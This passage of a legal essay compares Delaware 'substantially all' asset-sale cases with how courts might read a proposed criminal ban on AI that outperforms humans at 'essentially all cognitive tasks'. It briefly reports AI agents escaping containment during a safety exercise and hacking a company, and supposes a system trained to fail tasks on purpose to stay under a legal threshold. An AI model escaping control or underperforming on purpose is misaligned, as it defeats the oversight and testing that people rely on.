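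He also said he would have been more willing to combine the transactions if they had been closer together in time, if Liberty had been struggling to repay bonds that were about to fall due, or if it had removed the businesses that produced its cash. The earliest bonds were due in 2013, and most of the debt was due between 2023 and 2031. Liberty was also keeping QVC, a television shopping channel that was its main source of cash.

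Liberty could have won even if Laster had added the four transactions together, because it kept QVC. In the Delaware cases on asset sales, companies that kept a substantial business able to support itself usually won. Liberty argued that the four transactions together still did not amount to substantially all of its assets, but Laster did not have to decide that question.

### How much does the appeal settle?

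The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company, N.A. v. Liberty Media Corporation* (Holland, 2011), relying on *Sharon Steel* alone. New York law governed the indenture, and the court left open whether New York's highest court would adopt the step-transaction doctrine. The Supreme Court's decision therefore supports counting sales together when they are part of a plan to liquidate, but it doesn't establish Laster's three tests as New York law.

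The trustee also argued that the indenture's phrase "transaction or series of transactions" required the court to add the four together. Holland traced the phrase to advice that a bar association committee published five months after *Sharon Steel*, and concluded that the phrase only confirmed the approach in that case. He pointed out that bondholders could have asked for more protection. A model clause from 1965, for example, requires a company to consider each transfer of a substantial part of its assets "together with all prior" transfers, so nobody would have to prove that the transfers were part of a plan.

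Courts have a good reason not to add up every sale automatically. An active company replaces most of its businesses over time, and Liberty was buying businesses as well as giving them away. If a court added up only what left, almost any such company would eventually reach the threshold, even if it had grown. But if stockholders have to prove that the sales were part of a plan, they may never get a vote, even when the company sells most of what it owns. Suppose a company sells 38% of its assets, the share that was not enough in *Altieri*, and pays the money to its stockholders. If it does this four times, each time selling 38% of what remains, it will have about 15% of its original assets left.

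This example assumes that the reasoning in the bond cases applies to Section 271, as Laster thought it did. He saw no reason for an undefined "substantially all" to mean different things in an indenture and a corporate statute, since both give companies freedom to make deals while protecting people from radical change. The Delaware Supreme Court had been more cautious in *B.S.F.*, where it treated the phrase as a question about that particular contract, but Laster read the decision narrowly, and the appeal did not address the point. Stockholders may also need less protection from gradual change than bondholders do, because they can replace the directors.

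### Assets that belong to a subsidiary

A company can also split its assets among several legal owners. In *Hollinger*, International argued that Section 271 did not apply to the sale of the *Daily Telegraph* because a British subsidiary, six levels down a chain of companies, owned the newspaper business, so International was not selling any of its own assets. The statute refers to a corporation's sale of "its" property, and Delaware courts normally treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. International also cited a brief 1973 ruling by Marvel, which suggested that the parent's vote as the subsidiary's only stockholder was enough. Several other states had passed laws expressly giving the parent's stockholders a vote, and International argued that Delaware's legislature could have done the same.

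Strine found that the subsidiaries had played almost no part in the decision. International ran the auction, its lawyers negotiated the contract, and it guaranteed the subsidiary's promises to the buyers. The subsidiaries' boards then approved the sale in meetings of about five minutes each.

Strine tested the argument by supposing that International sold all four of its newspaper groups, each through a subsidiary. International would be left with only cash, but on its own argument it would have sold none of its assets, so its stockholders would have no vote. Since most public companies hold their main businesses through subsidiaries, the statute would protect very few stockholders. Strine saw no need to treat a subsidiary as separate for every purpose just because it is separate for some, such as limiting liability. He compared this to an eighteen-year-old being old enough to join the military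 but not to buy a drink.

He also saw advantages in International's position, which would give companies a clear rule and leave more decisions to directors. He clearly leaned toward requiring a vote in such cases. He did not rule on the point because the sale fell short of "substantially all" even if he treated the newspaper as International's own, and he did not want to settle an important question in a hurry.

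The legislature settled most of this question the next year. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2005 Amendments to Corporate Law* (2005), an amendment that took effect in August 2005 treats the assets of a wholly owned and controlled subsidiary as the parent's under Section 271. If International sold all four groups today, its stockholders would have to approve. The amendment also lets a parent move assets down to such a subsidiary without a stockholder vote, because the parent's stockholders still own them indirectly. The Delaware Code still defines a subsidiary for this purpose as an entity "wholly-owned and controlled, directly or indirectly, by the corporation".

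That definition has the same weakness as a plain "all". A subsidiary that issues a single share to an outsider is no longer wholly owned. *Clarity or Confusion*, by the lawyers Morton and Reilly, describes a larger version. Suppose a subsidiary has issued 100 shares, all to its parent, and its charter allows it to issue 900 more. A buyer that takes those 900 owns 90% of the subsidiary and can absorb the rest through a short-form merger without a vote by the parent's stockholders. In another version, the subsidiary merges with a company the buyer owns.

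Morton and Reilly warned that a court might require a vote anyway, since neither method would work unless the parent cooperated. According to the legislators' summary, the amendment does not address partly owned subsidiaries, so Strine's reasoning about who really controls a sale could still apply to them. The word "controlled" is also unclear. If it means more than the power that comes with owning all the shares, a parent might escape the amendment by giving a wholly owned subsidiary enough independence. The parent would then risk losing control of a valuable business, which should discourage most companies from trying.

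### When does the part held back matter?

The size of what a company keeps is a poor guide to whether it has sold "substantially all" of its assets. Winter cited *Campbell v. Vose* (1975), in which a company transferred its only operating asset but kept bank balances, promissory notes and investments that made up two-thirds of its assets by book value. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and several other states, still held that the company had sold all or substantially all of its assets. UV held nothing back from its last sale, but the sale failed the test because the court measured it against the company's earlier, much larger size.

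Timing also matters, because a company may hold back a business only until it finds another buyer. In June 2000, the directors of Dexter, a Connecticut company, approved the sale of two of its three main businesses to different buyers. That left Dexter with a 75% stake in the third, Life Technologies. Dexter had already decided to look for a buyer or merger partner for what remained, and six days later Invitrogen offered to buy Dexter to get the stake.

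Dexter planned to complete a $400 million sale without a stockholder vote. A rival bidder, International Specialty Products, asked a federal court to treat Dexter's deals as a single transaction, which would have required a vote. The judge acknowledged that Dexter intended to sell substantially all of its assets, but refused to combine the deals because the sale had a value of its own and the directors had not known that Invitrogen would make an offer.

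Laster struggled to reconcile this with *Sharon Steel*. UV had not known who its last buyer would be either, and its sales were spread over a much longer period. He thought the judge had applied the step-transaction doctrine too narrowly, and suspected that the bidder's motives had influenced the result. The bidder was offering $45 a share and Invitrogen $62.50, so an extra vote could have helped it block the better deal. Dexter's stockholders were already going to vote on the Invitrogen merger and the other sale. That may justify the outcome, but it doesn't show that Dexter was keeping Life Technologies in any lasting sense.

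## What changes when breaking the rule can mean prison?

Plant Industries had to put off a sale because it misjudged "substantially all", and Little Sandy Coal lost a tax credit because it couldn't prove its share. Someone who misjudged the definition of superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, so a developer could be guilty even if the system never worked, or if the developer had split it into pieces to keep each one below the threshold.

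Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Courts can't easily undo that if they later change their minds about the law. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005, partly because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm sincerely believed it was acting lawfully. By then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

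The sponsors describe their penalties as similar to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The AI bill's penalties are milder in one respect, since the federal offense of developing an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years in prison. But the nuclear offense requires a person to take part knowingly, while Reason reports that the AI bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The nuclear statute also defines an atomic weapon by its use of atomic energy and its main purpose, so a jury doesn't have to determine a proportion.

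The shipyard had to prove its own share, but in a criminal trial the government must prove every element of the offense, including the share, beyond a reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury. Suppose "essentially all" means at least 90%. The prosecution's expert testifies that a system outperforms people at 95% of cognitive tasks, and the defense's expert uses a different list of tasks and gets 70%. If the jurors think either list might be right, they have to acquit.

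### When is a criminal law too vague?

The vagueness doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. If it does neither, a court can refuse to enforce it at all.

An early example is *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). An Oklahoma law made it a crime for contractors on state projects to pay workers less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Supreme Court struck the law down because it defined neither term, so contractors had to guess what to pay and could go to jail if they guessed wrong. Employers in the same area paid different wages for the same work, so there was no single current rate, and the locality of a rural bridge could mean the nearest town, the county or something larger.

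But the Court has never required criminal laws to be exact. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it upheld the criminal part of the main federal antitrust law, which forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky*, he wrote the opinion overturning convictions under a state law against fixing prices above a product's "real value". Kentucky's courts had defined real value as the price the product would have sold for under fair competition and normal market conditions. Holmes thought that guessing at prices in a market that didn't exist was different from judging how a business was actually behaving.

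### *Johnson* and the imagined crime

The modern Court drew much the same distinction in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which normally carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The Armed Career Criminal Act set a minimum of fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Part of the Act's definition of "violent felony", known as the residual clause, covered any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun under this clause.

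Under the Court's precedents, a judge applying the clause had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, and decide whether that case was risky enough. Justice Scalia found that this left unclear how much risk was enough and how to identify the ordinary case, for instance whether a typical burglar enters an occupied home at night or an empty one during the day. The Court had tried to apply the clause in four earlier cases without finding a consistent method, and it now held the clause void.

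Prosecutors had warned that this would endanger dozens of laws with phrases like "substantial risk". Scalia answered that the Court did not doubt that laws applying such a standard to "real-world conduct" were constitutional. A jury can decide whether a man who fired a gun in a crowded street created a substantial risk, because it knows about the street, the crowd and the shots. The Court objected to applying an imprecise standard to a "judge-imagined abstraction". It struck down similar clauses for the same reason in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) and *United States v. Davis* (2019).

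*Dimaya* also matters for the corporate death penalty. Deportation is formally a civil matter, but the Court tested the deportation law in that case as strictly as a criminal one. Four justices did so because deportation is so severe, and Justice Gorsuch thought civil laws deserved a strict test in any case. Congress therefore couldn't be sure of avoiding that test by labeling the dissolution of a company civil.

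### Why businesses get less protection

Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation. The leading case is *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), about a village near Chicago that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that sold records and smoking accessories, sued before the village enforced the ordinance against it.

The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It reasoned that economic rules often cover a narrow subject, and that businesses plan their conduct carefully, can be expected to read the relevant law beforehand, and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court would accept less precision when the penalty was civil, and here the penalty was only a fine of up to $500. It also said that requiring knowledge or intent can make a law less vague, especially when the concern is fair notice. Because the ordinance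 did not restrict protected speech, Flipside had to show that it was vague in all its applications, but the ordinance plainly covered some of what the shop sold.

An AI company is more like Flipside than Samuel Johnson in most of these respects. It has lawyers, tests its systems, and can write to an agency. But the bill would also apply to individual engineers, and 20 years in prison is a far harsher penalty than a $500 fine.

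How much a knowledge requirement helps depends on what the defendant has to know. The law on designer drugs treats a substance as an illegal drug if its chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a banned one, and sellers can get up to 20 years in prison. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court held that the government must prove that the seller either knew the law controlled the substance or knew the features that brought it within the law.

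Suppose a ban on superintelligence worked the same way. A developer who had never tested her system and had no idea how capable it was would have a good defense. But a developer who had seen all the test results would know the relevant features, so she could be convicted even if she was unsure whether they added up to "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A recklessness requirement wouldn't protect her either if it concerned only what the system can do. Congress could protect her by punishing only "willful" violations, which usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

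### Would "essentially all cognitive tasks" survive?

A developer's lawyer would probably attack the denominator first, because there is no agreed way to divide thinking into tasks. Translation could count as one task or as one for each pair of languages. Counting every pair gives thousands of tasks that current AI does well, and these could far outnumber the few it does badly. As in *Connally*, the law would leave open both what to survey and how to count it. The developer could also compare the law to the one in *Johnson*, since a judge would have to imagine the whole set of tasks and then decide what share of it was close enough to all.

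The wording also leaves prosecutors a lot of choice. They could pick the tests on which a disfavored company's system did well and ignore the same results from another company. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court said that preventing arbitrary enforcement mattered even more than fair notice.

The government's best answer is that the case concerns a real system. Experts can test it on thousands of tasks, compare its results with people's, and tell the jury what they found. In *Johnson*, by contrast, evidence about what the defendant had done was irrelevant. The law on designer drugs supports the government. It applies a "substantially" standard to real chemicals, and federal appeals courts have repeatedly upheld it, including the Second Circuit in *United States v. Requena* (2020). A trial judge in Colorado found it too vague as applied to one drug in *United States v. Forbes*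 (1992), after hearing that scientists couldn't agree on how to measure similarity. That ruling is an outlier, but cognitive tasks raise a similar problem.

The government could also argue that the phrase clearly covers some systems. A system that beat the best people at every task anyone thought to give it would fall within any reading of "essentially all". *Johnson* weakens this argument a little, because Scalia wrote that a vague law isn't valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct. Even so, a defendant whose own conduct is clearly covered usually can't challenge the law for being vague as applied to other people.

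Judges would also rather narrow a vague law than strike it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against schemes to deprive others of "honest services" but limited it to bribes and kickbacks. A court could similarly uphold a ban on superintelligence by limiting it to systems that outperform people in every major kind of thinking, with only trivial gaps.

The Statement's phrase would therefore probably survive a challenge to the whole law, at least if Congress required proof of knowledge, but a prosecution over a system near the threshold would be much more vulnerable. The bill's phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" seems harder to defend, because it doesn't even set the threshold at nearly all of them. Most people would agree that a modern chatbot has a broad range and that a calculator doesn't, even though a calculator matches people at many kinds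 of arithmetic, but the phrase gives a jury very little help with systems in between.

The summary also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. Courts have accepted similar wording for guns, although it seems to make them rely on an imagined case again. Federal law defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that applies this definition to some kits of gun parts. The Court discussed one kit that a first-time user had turned into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. The case concerned the statute's meaning, not vagueness, but it shows how evidence can make such a standard concrete. An expert could similarly time how long it takes to improve an AI system, although researchers may disagree about when a modified system has become a new one. Justice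 Kavanaugh wrote separately and pointed to the willfulness requirement as protection for sellers who might not realize that the law covered their kits.

The bill's list of precursor traits raises the same issue on a smaller scale. According to Reason, the first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was used in research. People can argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly", but the argument would be about one measured rate, and Holmes accepted that kind of judgment of degree in *Nash*.

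A developer might do better by arguing that the ban restricts speech, because courts apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly to laws that restrict speech. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, but the courts have not settled whether an AI system's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

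### The rule of lenity

Most defendants don't need to have a law struck down if they can persuade a judge to read it narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Chief Justice Marshall explained in 1820 that the rule protects individual rights and leaves the legislature, not the courts, to define crimes. If a court could read "essentially all" as either 80% or 95%, it should choose 95%, the narrower reading, under this rule.

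The justices disagree about how ambiguous a statute must be for lenity to apply. In some cases the Court has required "grievous ambiguity", meaning that after trying every other method of interpretation, the judge can still only guess what Congress meant. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), a majority read a law against "carrying" a gun during a drug crime to cover a gun locked in a car's glove compartment. It refused to apply lenity because most statutes are ambiguous to some degree. In other cases the Court has asked only whether a reasonable doubt remains about the statute's scope.

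Two justices set out the opposing views in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Wooden had broken into ten units of a storage building in one night, and the government counted the break-ins as ten "occasions" under the same Act as in *Johnson*. All nine justices agreed that they were one occasion. Gorsuch would have relied on lenity. He thought that the requirement of "grievous" ambiguity had no basis in the older cases, and that judges who still have a reasonable doubt after considering the text, structure and history should favor liberty. Kavanaugh replied that judges who use all the ordinary tools can nearly always find a best reading, so lenity should rarely matter. He thought courts could better protect people who lacked fair warning by insisting on proof of a guilty state of mind.

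The Court hasn't settled this. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), about penalties for not reporting foreign bank accounts, only Justice Jackson joined the part of Gorsuch's opinion that relied on lenity. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), about a mayor who took $13,000 from a company after it won city contracts, the majority narrowed a bribery law without invoking lenity, though Gorsuch wrote separately that the decision really rested on it. In *VanDerStok*, the majority didn't apply lenity in the gun sellers' favor because it found the statute clear enough.

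The disagreement matters more for phrases like "substantially all" than for most words. Suppose a system outperforms people at 85% of the tasks that experts on both sides accept. A judge who follows Kavanaugh would consider dictionaries, the purpose of the ban and perhaps the percentages that agencies have used elsewhere, and might well conclude that 85% is enough. A judge who follows Gorsuch would ask whether a reasonable reader could still doubt that 85% is enough. Such a reader surely could, since even the tax and pension cases conflict on that figure, so the developer would go free. Neither approach would help the developer of a system that outperforms people at 99% of the tasks.

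Lenity can also affect a civil case. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a company had paid a tax on a kit that its owner could assemble either as a lawful rifle or as a short-barreled one, which the law taxed. The controlling opinion applied lenity because the same definition also determined criminal liability. If the government sued only to dissolve an AI company, the company's lawyers could cite that decision to argue for the narrower reading.

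### What could an agency settle?

Developers would ask the bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence for a clearer line, but how far they could rely on its answer would depend mostly on what Congress had authorized it to do.

*Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes. The Sixth Circuit applied the decision in January 2025 when it rejected the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rules. Even if the agency's reading might be permissible, that no longer mattered, because the court thought a different reading was best.

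But an agency can still settle a question if Congress authorized it to define the term or to "fill up the details" of a general scheme. One example in *Loper Bright* is a law that requires companies to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Commission's regulations define it. The judge then decides only how far the agency's authority extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

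Overtime law shows how courts treat a number chosen by an agency. Congress exempted executive, administrative and professional workers from the right to overtime, and told the Labor Department to define those terms. The department's definitions require a minimum salary as well as certain duties. In September 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the department's power to set a minimum salary, because Congress had expressly delegated the task of defining the terms. Two months later a trial judge in Texas struck down a large increase in the minimum, because salary had started to displace the duties that the statute was about. By the same reasoning, an AI department with express authority to define "essentially all" could probably set it at 90% of a published set of tasks, but probably not at 40%.

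An agency without such authority can seriously undermine fair notice. For years the federal firearms agency told people that most bump stocks, which let a rifle fire much faster, were legal. In 2018 it decided that they were machine guns and that owners who didn't destroy them or hand them in could face up to ten years in prison. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the agency's 2018 reading of the statute was wrong.

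Roll Call reports that the new department would write rules for AI development. A sentence telling the department to define superintelligence would be stronger evidence of delegation than a general power to make rules, so Congress would be wise to include one.

Congress can let an agency decide what is a crime. The Supreme Court has allowed this since at least 1911, when it upheld the prosecution of shepherds who grazed sheep in a forest reserve in violation of an agency's regulations. Congress has to set the penalty itself and give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court left open whether Congress must give more guidance when an agency's rules carry criminal penalties. Some justices want stricter limits, but a six-justice majority kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fee that pays for phone service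 in poor and rural areas. The Ninth Circuit applied that test the same year in *United States v. Pheasant*, the prosecution of a man for riding a dirt bike on federal land at night without a taillight.

### A published test or an advance ruling

Suppose the department listed 200 tasks, specified how to score a system against people, and set the threshold at 180. A developer whose system passed 150 would know that the system was legal, and a jury would decide how many tasks a system had passed without having to interpret a vague phrase. This would answer most of the objections from *Connally* and *Johnson*.

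It would also make evasion easier. A developer could train a system to fail 21 of the tasks to stay one short of the threshold, much as a company might keep one desk to avoid selling "all" of its assets. The department could publish the types of task, the scoring method and the threshold but keep the exact questions secret, as examiners do for a driving test. Developers would have fair notice of what the department was measuring, although they would be less able to predict their score.

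An advance ruling could settle whether a particular system falls under the ban. The IRS used to issue such rulings for company reorganizations, and the bill already has a suitable process. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Stan adds that a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI once the temporary pause ended. The department couldn't permit superintelligence, since that ban is permanent, but it could rule that a planned system would fall outside the definition.

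Such a ruling would give a developer some protection in court even if the ruling later proved wrong. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army's engineers had long described the permit requirement as limited to waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court agreed that the statute was broader, but held that the company should have had a chance to show that the engineers' regulations had misled it. A developer could use the same defense only if the system it built matched the one it had described. This is a serious limit because developers often learn what a system can do only after training it.

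The department would also need time to write a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a different proposal because it attaches liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. That proposal left a federal agency to develop the tests later with the companies it would be testing. The critique compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. If a ban on superintelligence took effect at once and its definition took four years, prosecutors and developers would have only the words of the statute during that time.

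## How would a court probably read a ban on AI that beats humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks"?

No judge has had to answer this question, so any prediction is an inference from cases about companies, taxes, pensions and other crimes. This section applies the reasoning in those cases to one imaginary system. Suppose Congress makes it a crime to knowingly develop an AI system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, and the law does not define it.

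Suppose a company trains a system, and the experts on both sides agree on a list of 100 cognitive tasks, though real experts probably wouldn't. The system clearly beats the best human at 92 of them. It is worse than a competent professional at the other eight, which include negotiating in person, supervising junior staff and running a project for several years.

The prosecution's economist weights each task by the wages of people who do it as their main job. Few people work mainly as negotiators, so the eight tasks make up only 3% of the total. The defense's economist divides each person's wages among tasks by the time they spend on each. Nearly all managers negotiate and supervise, so by this measure the eight tasks make up 30%. The system therefore beats humans at 92% of tasks by number, 97% by the prosecution's weighting and 70% by the defense's.

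| Reading of "essentially all" | 92% (number of tasks) | 97% (wages by main job) | 70% (wages by time spent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | Arguable | Yes | No |
| *Gimbel* test | Depends on the eight tasks | Probably yes | Arguable |
| At least 85% | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 95% | No | Yes | No |

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether 92% is enough, because how big a gap we ignore depends partly on what is missing. A landlord with eight empty flats out of 100 could fairly say that essentially all of them were let. But a surgeon would be misleading people if she said that essentially all her patients survived when eight in 100 had died.

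The *Gimbel* test accounts for this because courts applying it consider how important the affected part is as well as how large. By percentage alone, Delaware's cases would help the prosecution even at 70%, because 68% was enough in *Thorpe*. But the company in *Thorpe* would have had little left that could earn money. People who still did work worth 30% of all wages would be more like the company in *Hollinger*, which kept a substantial business. The Delaware cases leave open what happens when the percentage is as high as in *Thorpe* but what remains is substantial, as in *Hollinger*.

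A judge in a criminal case would probably hesitate to use the qualitative test as Marvel did in *Katz*, where the character of the deal made up for a modest share of the assets, because that would extend a crime beyond its wording. It would be safer to use the test as an additional requirement, so that a system with an important gap fell outside the ban even if it beat humans at a high share of tasks.

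The choice of measure matters much more than the choice between 85% and 90%. Choosing between those percentages could decide a pension case, but it makes no difference here because none of the three figures falls between them.

### What would the prosecution have to prove?

The judge, not the jury, would decide what the statute means, including whether to count tasks or weight them by value. The prosecution has a decent argument for counting, because the statute refers to tasks and doesn't mention their value. The defense could answer that courts usually measure a company's assets by value even though Section 271 doesn't mention value either.

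If the judge chose to count tasks, the jury would still have to be sure of the count. Suppose the system beat the best human only narrowly at four of the 92 tasks, and the defense's expert plausibly attributed those results to luck. The jurors might then be sure of only 88 tasks. They would convict if the threshold was 85% and acquit if it was 90%, so the choice between those thresholds would matter after all.

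Jurors might also have to agree on which tasks the system beat humans at. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court required jurors in a drug case to agree on which violations made up the "continuing series" that the statute punished. A defense lawyer could argue that even if all twelve jurors believe the system beat humans at 90 or more tasks, they must agree on the same 90. The prosecution would reply that the tasks are only evidence of one fact, the system's overall ability. The prosecution's argument seems better, but no court has considered it.

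The rule of lenity is hard to apply here because which measure is narrower depends on the AI system. In this case, the defense's weighting gives the narrower reading. But another system might beat people at only 70 tasks that made up 97% of wages, and then counting tasks would be narrower. The statute has to mean the same thing for every defendant, so a judge can't choose whichever measure helps the one in court. A court could apply lenity consistently by requiring a very high share by every reasonable measure. The company would then be acquitted unless the prosecution could show that weighting tasks by time was unreasonable.

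Judges who share Gorsuch's view of lenity would probably reach that result. Those who agree with Kavanaugh would be more likely to pick the best measure, and the company could well lose if that was the number of tasks. Overall, the company seems more likely than not to win, mainly because it is unclear which measure applies. But it would almost certainly lose if its system failed at only one task and that task was trivial by any measure.

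### Two systems that reach the threshold together

Suppose the company had instead built two systems, one that beats people at 60 of the tasks and another that beats them at 55. Both systems beat people at 23 of the tasks, so together they cover 92. Has the company built a system that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks?

A judge would probably begin with the word "system". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". If the company sold one app that passed each request to whichever model was better at it, the app would be a program, so prosecutors could test it as a single system without using the step-transaction doctrine.

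The doctrine is more useful if the company sells the two systems separately. Under Laster's interdependence test, a judge would consider whether either product made sense without the other. If both sold well on their own, the company would be in a similar position to Liberty Media, which won. The end-result test would give prosecutors a better chance, particularly if they had emails showing that engineers had planned one product and split it in two on a lawyer's advice.

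But those tests come from civil cases, and a criminal court would be reluctant to create an offense by analogy. When Congress wants to punish people for splitting something up, it usually says so. Banks and casinos have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a payment to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for just under $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government hadn't proved he knew that splitting the payment was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. The Sanders-Casar bill's penalty for attempts to "circumvent" the ban would give prosecutors a firmer basis than *Sharon Steel* or *Liberty Media*, but Congress should specify what the developer has to know.

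The asset cases are also a poor guide to how AI systems combine. A company that sells 30% of its original assets and then another 30% has sold 60%, but two AI systems might be able to do things together that neither can do alone, or they might interfere with each other. The only reliable way to find out is to test them together. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. A court that tested one agent would learn little about what such a group could do.

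Laster's tests would hardly help if unrelated companies had built the two systems, because the tests all depend on what one seller planned. If connecting a system to a rival's product counts as "easily" modifying it under the Sanders-Casar summary, a lawful system could become unlawful as soon as the rival released its product. A judge would probably avoid that result by requiring proof that the developer knew about or intended the combination.

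### How good is the analogy?

Judges in the corporate cases disagreed about whether to use revenue, cash flow or sale prices, but all of these are measured in dollars. Cognitive tasks have no common unit, and even the number of tasks depends on who writes the list. If the experts had merged the company's eight failures into two broader tasks, the same system would have passed 92 of 94, or 98%. If they had divided each failure into five narrower tasks, it would have passed 92 of 132, or 70%.

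Wages are a common unit for comparing tasks, but a doubtful one here. Weighting by wages would give almost no weight to designing biological weapons or taking over computer networks, because hardly anyone earns a living that way, but it might give a lot to bookkeeping. In *Hollinger*, Strine could justify measuring by money because he thought Section 271 protects people's investments. A ban on superintelligence mainly protects people from losing control of machines, a harm that has no established price.

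Another difference is that a sale happens on a particular date, while an AI system's abilities depend on how people use it. Suppose the company's system beats people at 81 tasks when it answers simple questions, and at 92 when it can use other software and try several times. The Statement's phrase refers to what systems "can" do, which favors the higher figure. But a year after the system's release, users might discover a better way to instruct it, and the share of tasks at which it beats people could rise to 96% without any action by the developer.

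The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. If they can't use any, a calculator beats them at arithmetic. If they can use every tool, including the AI system itself, the system can hardly outperform them, since they could copy its answers. A testing agency could choose a sensible rule, but the statute's wording doesn't provide one.

A company planning a sale also knows what it owns. Its lawyers can calculate the share being sold before anyone signs, and its board can hold a stockholder vote to be safe. An AI developer may have to build a system to learn what share of cognitive tasks it does better than humans, and building that system is the act the law would prohibit. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would "supervise the destruction" of superintelligence, but the summary doesn't mention any protection for a developer who reports having built it by accident.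 Without such protection, a developer who got a worrying test result would have a reason not to report it.

These differences make the percentages in the older cases weak evidence, but a judge could still follow those cases' reasoning about what to count and why the remaining part matters.

### Would the ban's purpose outweigh its penalties?

Prosecutors would argue that courts should broadly read a law meant to prevent a catastrophe. Sanders's office described the bill's aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". A system that is bad at supervising junior staff might be just as hard to control as one that is good at it. If judges required a system to beat humans at 99% of cognitive tasks, a developer could leave a few harmless weaknesses in a dangerous system and stay within the law. If a court acquitted a developer and the system later proved uncontrollable,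 the harm could not be undone.

Courts have accepted similar arguments about public health. In *United States v. An Article of Drug* (1969), the government had seized a shipment of paper discs containing antibiotics, which laboratories used to find out which antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. The discs never touched the patient, yet the Supreme Court treated them as drugs, reasoning that it should give a liberal reading to a law that protects public health. But the case was about a seized product, and nobody faced prison.

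The defense would rely on lenity and on the words Congress chose. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court said that no law pursues its purpose at all costs. A ban on superintelligence would have to allow other AI, and its supporters seem to want that. Roll Call reports that Casar was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and stressed that his bill would not pause all AI systems. If the legislators had considered "most" and chosen "essentially all", the defense could also cite Easterbrook's point that Congress knows how to require a majority when it wants one.

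The defense has the better argument in a criminal trial. The ban's purpose is a good reason to ignore trivial gaps in a system's abilities, but a weaker reason to send someone to prison over a system with a large gap. A judge could ignore the trivial gaps and still require the system to outperform people at everything important. In a civil suit to stop a training run, a judge might be more willing to read the phrase broadly. But courts usually give the same words one meaning, as the company in *Thompson/Center Arms* successfully argued, so the narrower criminal reading would probably apply in the civil suit too. Congress could avoid this by writing a broader definition for court orders and inspections and a narrower one for prison sentences.

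### Looser and stricter wording

The imaginary company would probably lose under the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks", whichever measure the judge chose. Its system beats people at 92 varied tasks, and the phrase would arguably cover a system that matched people at 40. The company would have to rely on the ordinary-meaning argument from *Bond*, which would be strongest if the literal definition also covered chatbots that millions of people already used.

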